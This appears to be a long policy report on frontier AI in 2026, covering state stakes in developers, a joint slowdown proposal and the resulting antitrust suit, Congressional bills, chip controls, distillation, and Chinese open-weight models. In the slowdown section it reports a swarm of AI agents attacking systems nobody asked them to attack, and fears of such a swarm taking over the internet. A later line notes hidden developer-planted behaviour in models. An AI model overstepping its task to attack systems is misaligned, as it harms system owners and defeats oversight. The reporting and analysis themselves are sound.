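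Taking the same percentage of each company would burden them very differently. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little besides AI, whereas Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX also launches rockets. If a company is worth $4 trillion and its AI business accounts for $1 trillion of that, a 5 per cent stake in the whole company is worth $200 billion, equal to 20 per cent of the value of its AI business. The government could take 5 per cent of the AI business alone, but someone would first have to decide which data centres, engineers and profits belonged to it.

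In one respect, the burden would be heavier for OpenAI than for Google, because OpenAI has to keep selling shares to cover its losses and has no advertising profits to draw on. Sanders's bill would remove Google's advantage by separating its AI business from its search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic might then face a weaker Google, although their own investors would have lost half their holdings.

If the government took a flat 5 per cent of only the leading companies, it would have a financial reason to protect them from newcomers. Newsday reported that the tax in Sanders's bill would apply to any company that reached $200 million in annual AI sales, which would include many smaller developers. Under the bill, investors in a start-up would have to assume that it would give up half its shares if it succeeded, and they might put their money elsewhere. Developers that had already raised billions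 would then face fewer new competitors.

### What could happen to a company that refused

The 2026 talks were about voluntary gifts, so a developer could in principle decline. Microsoft and Meta showed little interest, and neither appears to have suffered for it. If the denial is accurate, Anthropic never discussed a stake, yet Lutnick lifted the export controls on its models, and Trump had dinner with Amodei in September.

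In two earlier deals, the administration asked a healthy company for something valuable in return for a decision that regulators are supposed to make on its merits. Nvidia paid for permission to export, and US Steel gave up some control to complete a merger. In June, Lutnick was discussing how the government should hold shares in AI companies while also deciding whether Anthropic could sell its best models. No public evidence suggests that he linked the two, but a chief executive in Anthropic's position could hardly have ignored the possibility. Semafor suggested that the export controls could become a step towards public ownership if Trump chose to apply pressure.

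A large developer can refuse to give up a stake, and can sue if officials retaliate, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon excluded it. A start-up waiting for the government to review its only product would probably hand over the 5 per cent, because doing so costs no cash and a month's delay could.

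## The proposal to slow AI together and the antitrust suit against it

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, publicly supported slowing the development of the most capable models. A developer that slows down alone can lose customers, but agreeing with competitors to slow down together may break antitrust law. Within a week, four subscribers sued the companies, and the FTC chairman warned against the antitrust exemption that Anthropic wanted.

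### Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough in time. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

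The argument has some force, because a long pause could have sent Anthropic's customers to OpenAI or Google without slowing the industry much. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause is worth little if it lapses as soon as they get close. Pausing has also become more expensive since February, because Anthropic has promised its suppliers large minimum payments whether or not it trains a new model.

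On 18 November, the day Anthropic sold its shares, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that they accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers cited the February decision as well. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* (2026) counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

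Some of the signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They and the safety researchers can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings, but they are unlikely to agree on whether it should restore the pause. So the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular remedy.

### What the four companies said

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed improving models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He did not propose to stop training models, and he set out three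 steps:

- Embedded evaluators. Each developer gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
- Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Global coordination. Democratic governments seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

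Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced agreement on 12 September. Outsiders can check whether a company has let evaluators in, but they would struggle to check whether a chief executive who favours a slower pace has slowed anything down.

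Amodei and Altman differed on whether they needed the government's permission. Amodei wrote that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, and that it would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

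The two men may have disagreed less than it seemed. OpenAI can invite evaluators into its offices without consulting anyone, and Anthropic had already promised to do so without a waiver. Amodei saw legal difficulties mainly in the second step, where competitors would discuss how fast to improve their products.

An American waiver would also leave the companies legally exposed in Europe, and Constantin points out that they have nobody there to ask for an exemption. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions on request in 2004, so companies in the European Union generally have to judge for themselves whether an agreement complies with competition law.

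By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, limit how far AI can take over its own development, and pace the best models. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He defended Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company's good practices attract recruits, which encourages competitors to copy them. He acknowledged that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

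In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages competitors to join both the race for safety and the race for superintelligence. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can set an example while behind its competitors, which weakens the argument that Anthropic has to stay ahead.

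### What the subscribers have to prove

The plaintiffs in Buist v. Anthropic are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. On 18 September, they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a subscription worth less. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they can prove).

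Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs must show that separate companies made an agreement, that it unreasonably harmed competition and that this harm injured them. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

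| Conduct | Legal position | What it could look like here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Section 1 applies, even if the companies put nothing in writing | Four developers agree to delay their next models by six months |
| Parallel conduct | Legal if each company decides for itself, even after watching the others | OpenAI reads Anthropic's announcement and decides to invite evaluators too |
| Joint petitioning | Generally protected, even if the companies want a law that hurts their competitors | Four developers ask Congress to limit the speed of AI progress |

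The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which protects joint petitioning, comes from Supreme Court decisions of the 1960s. The Court did not want antitrust law to punish people for asking the government to act. The doctrine has an exception for shams, such as baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a competitor. The plaintiffs say they object to what the companies arranged among themselves, not to the companies seeking regulation or an exemption, the Associated Press reported.

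The plaintiffs have difficulty showing that the companies had an arrangement at all, because they rely on public statements and press reports, without internal documents or confidential witnesses. They argue that Amodei's essay was the offer and the other executives' replies were the acceptance, so the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

Competitors can reach an illegal agreement without meeting. In Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939), a cinema operator sent film distributors the same written demands in a letter that named all of them. The distributors accepted important parts of the demands, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had conspired. But in Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Court held that plaintiffs can't proceed on parallel conduct alone and must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement.

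The September statements look more like general approval than an agreement. None of the published remarks specified how much the companies would slow down, for how long or with which models. Anthropic said it would keep its firmest promise on its own. Lehane's confirmation of several weeks of joint work is the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it shows private contact between competitors. If the companies were comparing safety tests, the contact was probably ordinary technical cooperation. If they were discussing release dates, the case is much stronger. The plaintiffs may never find out unless the court lets the suit proceed to the point where they can demand internal documents.

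The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating. The request is weak evidence of this, since a company trying to obey the law would also ask before acting. Altman's decision to go ahead without a waiver supports their case more strongly, but only if the work he planned required one.

Proving a loss could be just as hard. The plaintiffs sued six days after the executives' exchange, when subscribers had barely had time to receive a worse product. The court can issue an injunction against a threatened injury. To get damages, however, the plaintiffs would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement and how much more a subscription would then have been worth.

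If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, the companies' safety concerns may not excuse it. The plaintiffs don't allege that those concerns are fake. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom" is close to the engineers' argument. The companies would have a stronger defence if they could show that shared tests and evaluators produce models that customers trust more, because courts can count a better product as a benefit to competition.

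The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), which carried the same agency report. By early December, neither an answer from the companies in court nor a ruling had become public.

### The request for an exemption

Senators had discussed an antitrust exemption before Amodei published his essay. Earlier in the year, they had secured a narrow one for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026) in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But Congress had not enacted any exemption when the subscribers sued.

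FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought such companies wanted barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion.

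The administration took a similar view in October, calling the AI companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", or building lasting protection against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, considerably more than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request a ruse.

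The administration was more receptive to outside evaluators. Trump had rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". But by November, according to Amodei, the White House had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence recommending that the whole industry adopt measures similar to embedded evaluators. Such measures don't require developers to discuss release plans with one another.

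*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, quotes antitrust experts without naming them. Most of them also rejected a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier models directly, arguing that the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep the public safe.

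The guidance could be a business review letter. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which states whether it currently intends to challenge it. Miller also argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A letter may well be enough for developers that want to share test results. But it would not stop subscribers from suing, so developers that want to discuss the pace of AI development have a reason to ask Congress for protection.

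Regulation and the exemption carry different risks for small developers, though Ferguson treated them as parts of one scheme. Congress debates a law in public, and a small developer can lobby against it or challenge it in court. Under a broad exemption, the four largest laboratories could agree on terms in private, and a small developer might learn of them only when they became the industry standard.

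### Who would pay for safety rules

In June, Anthropic proposed mandatory tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. In September, Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that the company calling for a slowdown was also winning the race.

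The accusation is plausible because compliance is largely a fixed cost. Suppose that testing, audits and legal work cost every developer $50 million a year, and that serving customers again costs 40 cents per dollar of revenue. Compliance would then take about 0.2 per cent of the revenue left after serving costs for a developer with $40 billion of revenue, and about 17 per cent for one with $500 million.

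Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down frontier companies and leave their challengers alone. His example was SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue.

He overstated the exemption a little. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish some information about it and report serious safety incidents. That amount of computation is a little over a tenth of the estimated total for training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A start-up with a very large model and few customers therefore has some duties, though much lighter ones than OpenAI's. MiniMax and Z.ai both had revenue far below $500 million in 2025.

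A company that crosses the $500 million revenue line faces a sudden extra cost. In the example, compliance would take a tenth of its revenue in the first year above the line. That would soon become a minor expense for a company growing as fast as Anthropic did in 2025, but it would be a more lasting burden for a developer whose sales settled at $600 million.

A slowdown could either protect the leaders or help others catch up, depending on who has to slow down. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead of a follower and both normally improve at the same speed. If a rule halves only the leader's speed, the leader makes nine months' worth of progress in the next 18 months while the follower makes 18. The follower has then caught up:

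9 + (½ × 18) = 18

If the rule halves both developers' speeds, the follower needs 18 months instead of nine to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage in time doubles.

Amodei prefers to limit only the very best models and place no limits on those catching up, including open-weight ones. He says this would hurt the frontier companies' business interests. But in his September essay, he wrote that coordinated pacing would give these companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Both statements can be true only if the frontier companies keep their positions relative to one another while all of them lose ground to the companies behind them.

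Even that version has advantages for the leaders. Companies that slowed down together could save money that competition now forces them to spend on research. Anthropic would save less in the short run because it has already committed to buying so much compute. It could instead sell more of that compute to customers, if they still wanted it.

Once the followers reached the frontier, the limit would apply to them too, so they could match the leaders but not overtake them by building a much better model. Developers would then compete more on price and distribution, where Google's advertising profits and large audience give it a big advantage. Amodei's proposal is therefore better for challengers than Ferguson suggests, though it would help them more in catching up than in winning.

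### The proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The department already tests models, and in June it used export rules to take Anthropic's best ones off the market. An act of Congress would give it clearer powers than those rules do.

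| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Probable effect on a smaller developer it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Lower compliance costs than the other two |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Delay, which is most damaging to a company with only one product |
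| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties and possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Higher fixed costs, but a chance to catch up if the limits bind only the leaders |

For challengers, the coverage threshold in the final text will matter as much as the duties. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt a start-up with a strong model but few sales. A threshold based only on capability or training compute could subject that start-up to the same reviews as OpenAI, with a small fraction of the money. The choice of threshold matters most in the MONITOR Act, because of the wait for approval.

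Liability under the SAFE AI Act is less like a fixed cost, because expected damages should grow with sales. The act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and a model with a billion users has more opportunities to cause harm than one with a thousand. But a single very large claim that Google could pay from a few weeks' profits could bankrupt a start-up, so small developers might depend on insurers to stay in business.

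None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft in September would have overridden them and imposed a duty of care on AI companies, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Under the December proposals, a developer could still have to comply with several sets of rules, which is easier for a company with a large legal department.

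Amodei nevertheless wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and he opposes using federal regulation to weaken existing liability. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses these passages. A company that cared only about compliance costs would usually prefer a single federal rule and a shield against lawsuits. Amodei's position is therefore some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself, though Anthropic can also afford the extra rules better than most of its challengers.

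The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's plan, since it provides for both evaluators inside companies and limits on the growth of capabilities. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and in September Amodei was worried about what a swarm of agents could do within 6 to 12 months.

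## Chinese developers between Washington and Beijing

Chinese developers have to deal with both the American and Chinese governments, while their American competitors answer mainly to their own. Washington limits which chips Chinese developers can buy and, in some cases, which customers they can serve. Beijing supports them with money and cheap computing power, but it also presses them to use Chinese chips and restricts their staff's travel. It has also undone the sale of one start-up to an American company.

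DeepSeek, Moonshot and Manus have faced this pressure at different points. Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund manager, founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. The company's R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025 because it came close to OpenAI's best models at a much lower price. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models. Manus sells an AI agent that runs on other companies' models.

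### Chips that both governments restrict

Since October 2022, US export rules have kept Nvidia's best AI chips out of China. Nvidia responded with weaker versions, but the Commerce Department thought these were still too powerful and tightened the rules a year later. DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

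The Trump administration then changed the rules several times, and Beijing added its own restrictions. Most of what is known about the Chinese measures comes from Reuters and the Financial Times, because Beijing seldom publishes them.

| Period | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules | No comparable step |
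| July to September 2025 | Agrees to license the H20, later for 15% of the revenue | Questions Nvidia about security risks in the H20 and reportedly tells large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip |
| November 2025 | No comparable step | Reportedly bans foreign AI chips from new data centres with state funding |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | Allows the much stronger H200 case by case, for 25% of the revenue | Reportedly stops deliveries at customs, then approves some purchases, including by DeepSeek |

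Under the January rule, Nvidia can ship China at most half as many H200s as it sells in the United States. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Officials in Beijing seem to agree, since they have discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run, so it went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for serving. Chinese chips may need large customers like DeepSeek in order to improve, but the failed attempt delayed DeepSeek's model and took months of its researchers' time.

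China as a whole also has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch AI found that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States, and about 10 per cent to China.

### What Beijing pays for

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, found that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. Z.ai, which the committees call by its older name, Zhipu, raised money from state-backed investors in several cities in 2025. According to the Financial Times, some provinces have also cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips rather than Nvidia's. The discount helps offset the Chinese chips' higher power consumption.

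State support matters most to developers with small revenues. Z.ai's research compute alone cost several times its revenue in early 2025, and few private investors will fund that for long. But Chinese state money is not obviously larger than American private money. A national AI fund that Beijing set up in January 2025 had about $8 billion, and Anthropic raised about 13 times as much when it went public. Local governments and state companies add more, but the total is hard to calculate.

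According to the House committees, China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A developer that publishes its models is therefore following government policy, although it may also have good commercial reasons to publish them.

### American companies that use Chinese models

American limits on DeepSeek began with government devices. In early 2025 the US Navy, NASA and several states, including Texas and New York, barred their staff from using DeepSeek, whose app sends data to servers in China. Congress went further that December, passing a defence act that orders the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and restricts contractors' use of them in work for the department.

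Private companies remained free to use Chinese models, and many do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. The two House committees had been investigating since April, and their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results on 20 November.

US lawmakers looked closely at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one that was embedded in a larger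 system could take six months.

The chairmen compare these models with the network equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of their 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a record of which models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Much like the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the contract ban would affect private companies through what they sell to the government.

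The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own machines without sending data to China, and can keep running it even if the developer disappears. Replacing one model in six months is also much easier than rebuilding a telephone network. The chairmen are more convincing when they say that buyers may not know what they are running. Anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product, and ordinary tests may miss behaviour that its developer put there.

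*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted industry experts in August who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Their warning is hard to dismiss, because the committees themselves found that American developers offer nothing with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

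### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers from using it to build competing ones.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In February 2026, it wrote to the House Select Committee that people at DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access limits, partly by sending requests through outside services that hid their origin. Anthropic published more detailed accusations later that month. It had found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and attributed them to three developers.

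| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic said the developer wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers and harmless rewrites of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools and computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

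Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses, details attached to the requests and information from other companies. In Moonshot's case, it matched some of those details to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the accounts it linked to MiniMax moved nearly half their traffic to that model within a day. Outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. However, the House committees cite federal investigations that also found proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

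DeepSeek had already responded to the earlier accusation in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. It wrote that it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, although web pages it had collected contained text from OpenAI's models. That is plausible for 2024, when such text was widespread online, but it doesn't address Anthropic's later charge about fraudulent accounts. Elon Musk and other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy because it had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books. The criticism is fair, but it has no bearing on whether the three developers broke Anthropic's terms.

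It is harder to say how much the distillation helped. In 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from R1 to teach smaller models to reason, and they improved a great deal. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of that number, so they can hardly explain the company's success. Moonshot's 3.4 million and MiniMax's 13 million are large enough to have made a real difference to particular skills, such as coding. They could not have replaced the first and largest stage of training, for which DeepSeek-V3 used nearly 15 trillion tokens. At 1,000 tokens each, all 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 per cent of that.

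American developers have responded by restricting access. OpenAI blocked its API in China in July 2024. Anthropic did not sell Claude there either, and in September 2025 it also barred majority-Chinese-owned companies in any country. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that this would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. After the fraudulent accounts were discovered, Anthropic tightened checks on the account types that the networks had abused most often, such as those for students and start-ups. OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, which gives competitors less to copy.

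All of these measures can be evaded. Anthropic says one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the suspicious requests with ordinary ones. Stricter identity checks would catch more of these accounts but would also annoy honest customers.

### Engineers who need permission to travel

Beijing also worries about technology leaving the country. DeepSeek staff began surrendering their passports in March 2025, soon after R1's success, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The Wall Street Journal reported that around then the authorities also warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. The authorities feared that researchers might reveal secrets, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that the US government might detain executives as bargaining chips. *China restricts travel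 for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that by May 2026 the restrictions also covered leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba.

The travel restrictions protect Chinese developers from the kind of recruitment through which Thinking Machines lost three of its founders, because Meta cannot easily hire an engineer who is unable to leave China. But the restrictions also keep researchers away from foreign conferences, customers and investors, and they may discourage talented students abroad from going home to work for DeepSeek.

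### Meta's purchase of Manus

In July 2025, Manus tried to avoid both governments' restrictions by closing its Chinese offices and moving to Singapore. According to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the move let it get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies and Chinese limits on taking technology and capital abroad. That December, Meta announced that it was buying the company for more than $2 billion and that no Chinese ownership would remain.

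In March 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) reported that officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. On 27 April, the NDRC prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. Meta said it had followed the law.

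Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the ban on the deal was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under China's 2021 investment review rules. Zhou explains that a foreign buyer must notify the authorities before it takes control of a business in a sensitive field, such as key technologies. A buyer with less than half the shares can still count as having control if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. The review can take up to 105 working days, or longer in special cases, and officials can reverse a completed deal.

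Being based in Singapore did not protect Manus because regulators look at where a company's technology, people and data come from. The NDRC gave no reasons in its one-line statement. Zhou suggests several, including unapproved exports of technology, the transfer of data connected to China, and an apparent attempt to avoid review by moving. Officials may have worried more about losing the engineers and setting a precedent than about losing the software, since Manus had no model of its own and its agent ran on Western ones. If Manus had succeeded, other Chinese founders could have followed it to Singapore and sold their companies to American buyers.

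Meta had cut its operational and data links with Manus by June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). A group of former investors then bought Manus back for $2 billion, Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported. The American venture capital firm Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale, did not take part. The Chinese technology company Tencent took over Benchmark's former stake and became the largest shareholder. By September, Manus was independent again under its founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). It then turned back towards the Chinese market after what Yu's *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (2026) describes as a failed attempt to expand abroad.

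Meta apparently recovered most of its money, and Manus survived intact, unlike Windsurf. Future Chinese start-ups may lose more than either Meta or Manus did. American founders can often sell to a richer rival, but Chinese founders can now count only on domestic buyers such as Tencent, which can offer less when Meta is not allowed to bid against them. A licence-and-hire deal would not avoid the problem either, because it depends on staff being free to change employer.

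### Why a developer short of chips gives its model away

In the summer of 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In its own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and trailed Claude Fable 5. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own computers. Moonshot has too few chips to serve the whole world itself, but Amazon's cloud or a company's own data centre can run the model on chips that Moonshot is not allowed to buy.

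Trust is another reason. A European bank or an American retailer may refuse to send customer data to a server in China, where the authorities could demand it. If the company runs the model on its own machines, the data stays there. Airbnb would probably be much less willing to use Qwen if every guest's message had to go to Alibaba.

Publishing a model also lets outsiders improve it. They find faults, make it run faster and adapt it to new chips, and Moonshot can use whatever they publish. It gets less from those who keep their improvements private. In early 2026, Anysphere built a coding model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and said that about three quarters of the total compute had gone into its own additional training. Moonshot gained a well-known user, but Anysphere owns the improved model and sells it as part of Cursor.

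The loss of revenue depends on how many chips the developer has. Suppose customers would spend $1 billion a year on using a model, and serving them costs 40 cents per dollar:

- A developer with enough chips for everyone keeps $600 million after serving costs if the model stays closed. If it publishes the weights and four fifths of the customers go to other hosts, it keeps $120 million, so publishing costs it $480 million a year.
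- A developer with chips for only a fifth of the customers keeps $120 million in either case. Publishing costs it nothing, as long as it can charge the same price.

In practice, other hosts will compete on price. If the second developer has to charge a quarter less, its revenue falls from $200 million to $150 million. Its serving costs stay at $80 million, so it keeps $70 million instead of $120 million. Publishing then costs it $50 million a year, a tenth of what the better-equipped developer gives up. A developer short of chips therefore loses less money by publishing, and export controls may have pushed Chinese developers towards openness.

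Chinese developers still need revenue to pay for their next models. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Some developers are now trying to collect from such users. The committees report that new licences require certain large companies to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Either step could bring in revenue or protect technology, but it would also weaken the trust that attracted foreign customers, who can keep the models they have already downloaded but cannot be sure of getting the next ones on the same terms.

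### How far behind the open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, then looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

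By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368. The gap grows by a day every day and shrinks when a better open model appears, so the gap at release is a fairer way to compare models. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out in December 2026.

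In October, Epoch AI found a longer gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. It combined the results of several hacking and security tests into one score. The best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Epoch AI warned that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

The estimates do not show that Chinese developers are twice as far behind in cybersecurity as in general ability, because Epoch AI tested a different company's model, and did so before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other estimates fall in between. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from an earlier six to ten months. Mozilla calculated a general gap of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

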